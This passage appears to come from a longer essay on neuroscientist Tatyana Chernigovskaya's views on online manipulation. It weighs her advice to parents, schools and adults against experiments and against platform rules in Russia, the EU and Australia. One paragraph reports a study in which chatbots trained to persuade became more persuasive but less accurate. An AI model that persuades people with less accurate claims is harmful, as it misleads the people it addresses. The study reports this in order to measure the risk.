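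The best reply to the sceptic concerns scale. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) questions the use of such experiments to rule out sizeable effects on society. An experiment changes one person's feed but not the feeds of that person's friends or the politicians they follow. If every feed changed at once, politicians would have reason to write differently, and Stray and colleagues expect the effects would be larger. They may be right, but rival campaigns might also adapt and cancel each other out, and these experiments can't show which would happen.

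### Whether people are becoming easier to manipulate

An experiment from 2023 can't show whether people were harder to sway in 2013. Researchers could test for such a change by showing comparable samples a set of false stories every few years and counting how many they believe. The set would need old fakes as well as new ones, because if people believed more of the new ones, that could just mean fakes had improved. Even this design is imperfect, because a ten-year-old fake looks crude to anyone who has seen recent ones.

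The feed experiments can't replace repeated measurements of susceptibility over time. In an earlier Facebook experiment, which *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* cites, people who subscribed to news sources from the other side became 0.96 degrees less polarised. The figure from X in 2024 was 2.1 degrees. The platforms and treatments differed, so the larger figure doesn't show that susceptibility doubled. Comparing young and old people in a single survey can't establish a trend either, because the young may become harder to fool as they age.

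One long data series tracks hostility between American parties. Stray and colleagues estimate that this hostility has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades, so the growth began well before ranked feeds. Hostility is also different from being easy to manipulate. A person who detests the other party may be very hard to manipulate into voting for it, though perhaps easier to fool with a false story about it.

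The tools of persuasion have improved, and AI chatbots are the clearest example. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring arguments to the individual added much less. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

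## What she says people and society should do

Chernigovskaya gave her fullest advice, mostly for parents and teachers, in her September 2024 interview with RIA Novosti. She wants them to limit what children do online, explain the dangers and name sites that children can trust. She gives adults less advice about their own habits and says almost nothing about what platforms or governments should do.

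### Bans and limits

Chernigovskaya thinks a total ban on the internet can't work, because children enter the digital world very early and nobody has ever managed to ban such a thing completely. She does think limits on time and content are possible. In St Petersburg University's English text of the interview, she gives the example of some expensive schools that let pupils use a gadget only for a short while in the evening, to call their parents and a friend. She says adults don't let children wander into areas run by gangs, and asks why they allow the same danger online.

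She supports some bans. She told RIA Novosti that universities should reject any student paper written partly by AI. She conceded that nobody can prove how much of a paper a machine wrote, so she proposed making students defend their papers aloud. She also called it ridiculous to expect a pause in AI development, because somebody would always carry on. Her doubts are about enforcement, which is a weaker objection to banning one service than to banning the whole internet.

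Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) reported in December that Russian authorities had blocked the gaming platform Roblox, after restricting Discord and YouTube the year before. One comment under a video about the decision read, "Carry on like this and soon I'll have no friends." Even a block that some people get around can shrink a service's audience, but children who move to another game will meet strangers there too.

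The evidence for limiting screen use is stronger at home than at school. In *Screen Media Use and Mental Health of Children and Adolescents*, Schmidt-Persson and colleagues (2024) asked about half of 89 Danish families to cut leisure screen time to three hours a week per person for two weeks. Their children's emotional and social difficulties eased compared with those of children in the other families, although everyone knew which group they were in. In *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing, phone use, and social media use*, Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared 1,227 pupils at 30 English schools. Pupils at schools that restricted phones used them less during the school day but not less overall, and their wellbeing was no better. The schools in Chernigovskaya's example may avoid this problem, because pupils who have to ring their parents in the evening are presumably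 boarders, and the school controls their evenings too.

Neither study measured whether children became harder to manipulate. A time limit may do little to protect them from manipulation if the feed ranks posts by engagement, because a child who stops after 20 minutes instead of two hours mostly misses the lowest-ranked posts.

### What parents can explain

"The only way out is to talk to children," Chernigovskaya said. She would tell them that the web is like a rubbish dump, and that anyone who goes there to play may end up in hospital. Parents and teachers should also say which sites they know to be safe.

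A list of trusted sites can keep a child away from a fraudulent shop or a chat room full of strangers. It helps less with a feed, because a parent may reasonably approve YouTube without knowing which video it will play next.

Her advice depends heavily on families, but she doubts that parents are ready for the job. She told RIA Novosti that people who buy a coffee machine read the manual or ring somebody who owns one, but young parents who grew up with computers often know nothing about how children develop, and grandparents often don't either.

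Her tone may be another problem. Asked how to make teenagers use punctuation, she said that moralising and prohibitions don't work, and suggested offering them a book with a likeable character who writes well. A teenager who meets friends online every day might well hear her comparison with a rubbish dump as moralising.

Short explanations have some effect, at least on adults. In *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news in the United States and India*, Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020) gave people a list of tips for spotting false news. The tips widened the gap in perceived accuracy between genuine and false headlines by 26.5 per cent in the United States and by 17.5 per cent among educated Indians online. They had no measurable effect in a rural part of northern India, so a warning that works for one audience may not work for another.

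Another method warns people about manipulation techniques before they meet them. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made short videos about techniques such as scapegoating and emotional language, and ran some of the videos as advertisements on YouTube (*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, 2022). Viewers tested within about a day were roughly 5 per cent better at recognising the techniques than people who had not seen the videos. The gain for each person is small, but the videos can be shown cheaply to millions of people.

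Both methods teach people to judge individual messages. They would not have helped the woman with the burglar alarm, because every report in her feed was true. Parents would have to explain that a feed can mislead by what it selects, which is less obvious.

### What schools can add

Chernigovskaya thinks information becomes knowledge only when somebody explains it, so she considers a smartphone no substitute for teachers, schools and universities, which "cannot all fit in your pocket". According to St Petersburg University, she said at the Russian Academy of Education conference that pupils in mass surveys prefer a teacher who listens and shows warmth to one who knows a lot.

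A large trial in Uganda supports her faith in teaching. In the *Informed Health Choices* trial (Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues, 2017), teachers at 60 of 120 primary schools spent a term showing children how to assess claims about medical treatments. The children learned, for example, that one person's recovery after a treatment doesn't prove that the treatment works. At the end of term, 69 per cent of them passed a test on such claims, compared with 27 per cent at the other schools. A year later the figures were 80 and 52 per cent. Parents who heard a podcast on the same ideas also improved, but they had lost most of that gain a year later.

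These results suggest that the effects of lessons may last longer than those of advice, which favours schools over the family talks she calls the only way out. But the children were judging health claims in a test, where they had time to think and a reason to be careful, and nobody knows how much of the skill they would use while scrolling through social media.

### Advice to adults

Her advice to adults has changed. In 2017, St Petersburg University reported her saying that only art could help people. At the Academy of Education conference, she complained that people don't let themselves calm down, turn off their gadgets and think about what future they want. In 2024, she recommended learning poems, prose and music by heart because memory needs constant training.

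In March 2025 she told St Petersburg University that AI should do routine work, such as sorting through thousands of X-rays, while people keep the tasks that need creativity and judgement. She tells her graduate students to stay vigilant and think critically, but admitted she did not know how they would apply the advice.

Of these remedies, switching off has the best evidence. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid American Facebook users to leave the site for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The users became slightly happier and less polarised on political issues, but they also knew less about the news. That is a drawback for anyone trying to resist manipulation, because people who follow the news less may be easier to fool about it.

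Chernigovskaya also suggested a human alternative to the recommendation system, though she didn't present it as one. When RIA Novosti asked how a miner who can't travel or go to concerts could keep his brain active, she told him to read good books, watch good films and get a list of recommendations from an expert. An expert's list has an advantage over a feed because it doesn't change according to what the miner can't stop watching. But it also reflects the expert's tastes, so the miner may give up on it.

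### Whether vigilance is enough

All this advice leaves it to individuals to resist manipulation, while the software adjusts to millions of people at once. Suppose a girl sees 300 posts a day, 15 of them play on her fears, and she recognises 12 of those. She misses three a day, or about 1,100 a year. If she lingers on those three, she will probably see more like them.

*Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues, 2021) reports that people were up to 26 percentage points better at picking out advertisements aimed at people like them after filling in a short questionnaire about their own personality. Reading a description of the targeted personality trait did not help, which suggests that general warnings about algorithms may be less useful than a few minutes of thinking about one's own weak points.

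Noticing is not a complete defence, however. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues found that advertisements matched to a person's personality were still more persuasive than unmatched ones, even when people were warned about the matching (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, 2025).

Vigilance is an imperfect defence, but it may be enough for most adults most of the time. Tailoring added little to the persuasiveness of AI chatbots in the British experiments, and changes to feeds have mostly shifted opinions by small amounts. Vigilance is less adequate for children, and for the lonely and housebound people whom Chernigovskaya says social media help most.

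### Rules for platforms

Her documented statements contain no proposals for regulating social networks, such as a duty to explain a feed, a right to switch off personalisation or a legal minimum age. She comes closest when she talks about AI. In 2025 she said the question was how to limit its functions and keep control of it, and that society must support the most talented people in working on this. She did not say what the limits should be or who should enforce them.

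Lawmakers in Russia, the European Union and Australia have meanwhile put duties on the platforms. Russia's law on recommendation technologies took effect on 1 October 2023. A service that uses these technologies must tell its users and publish, in Russian, its rules for using them, including what kinds of data it collects about people's preferences and where the data come from. The regulator, Roskomnadzor, can demand information and block services that don't comply. But the law doesn't require a service to offer a feed without personalisation, so a user who reads the rules and dislikes them can only leave. There seem to be no published data on whether people read the rules.

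The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that is not based on profiling. Profiling means analysing personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. The alternative need not be a chronological feed. TikTok, for example, offers Europeans videos that are popular where they live and around the world.

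Letting users choose their feed does little good if the platform keeps resetting their choice. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained that Facebook and Instagram returned users to the profiled feed after they had chosen another. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to keep users' choice in place and make the option easier to find, and Meta said it would appeal. In February 2026 the European Commission provisionally found that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the EU's Digital Services Act, citing endless scrolling, automatic play and highly personalised recommendations.

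The European option may do little for existing users, since switching off the ranked feed in the experiments on X and Facebook changed no attitudes within weeks or months. If ranking works partly by changing whom people follow, the choice probably matters most when somebody opens an account. A rule that made the unprofiled feed the default would then do more than a rule that let platforms hide it in a menu. Parents can get part of the same effect by choosing that feed when a child first joins, which would give Chernigovskaya's talks with children a practical result.

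Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required platforms including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts, even with a parent's permission. Companies can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, but children and parents face no penalty. French lawmakers have voted for a similar limit at 15, according to gmd.live.

Australia's online safety regulator reported that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million Australian accounts by mid-January 2026. That was more than two for every Australian aged 10 to 16, so the figure doesn't measure how many children stopped using social media. Children can also watch a lot without an account. The law is closer to the limits on content that Chernigovskaya favours than to the total ban she dismisses, because under-16s can still use the rest of the internet. Isolated teenagers are among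 those it harms, because they lose a way to reach people.

Age limits also need a way to check ages. In Russia anyone can open material labelled 18+ by stating that they are 18, and the country's human rights commissioner, Tatyana Moskalkova, has proposed mandatory checks, according to www1.ru's *Mandatory age verification for internet users may be enshrined in law* (2025). Mandatory checks would make limits on what children see easier to enforce, but adults would have to prove their age too. Depending on the method, this could add to the personal records held in other people's databases, which Chernigovskaya worried about in 2017.
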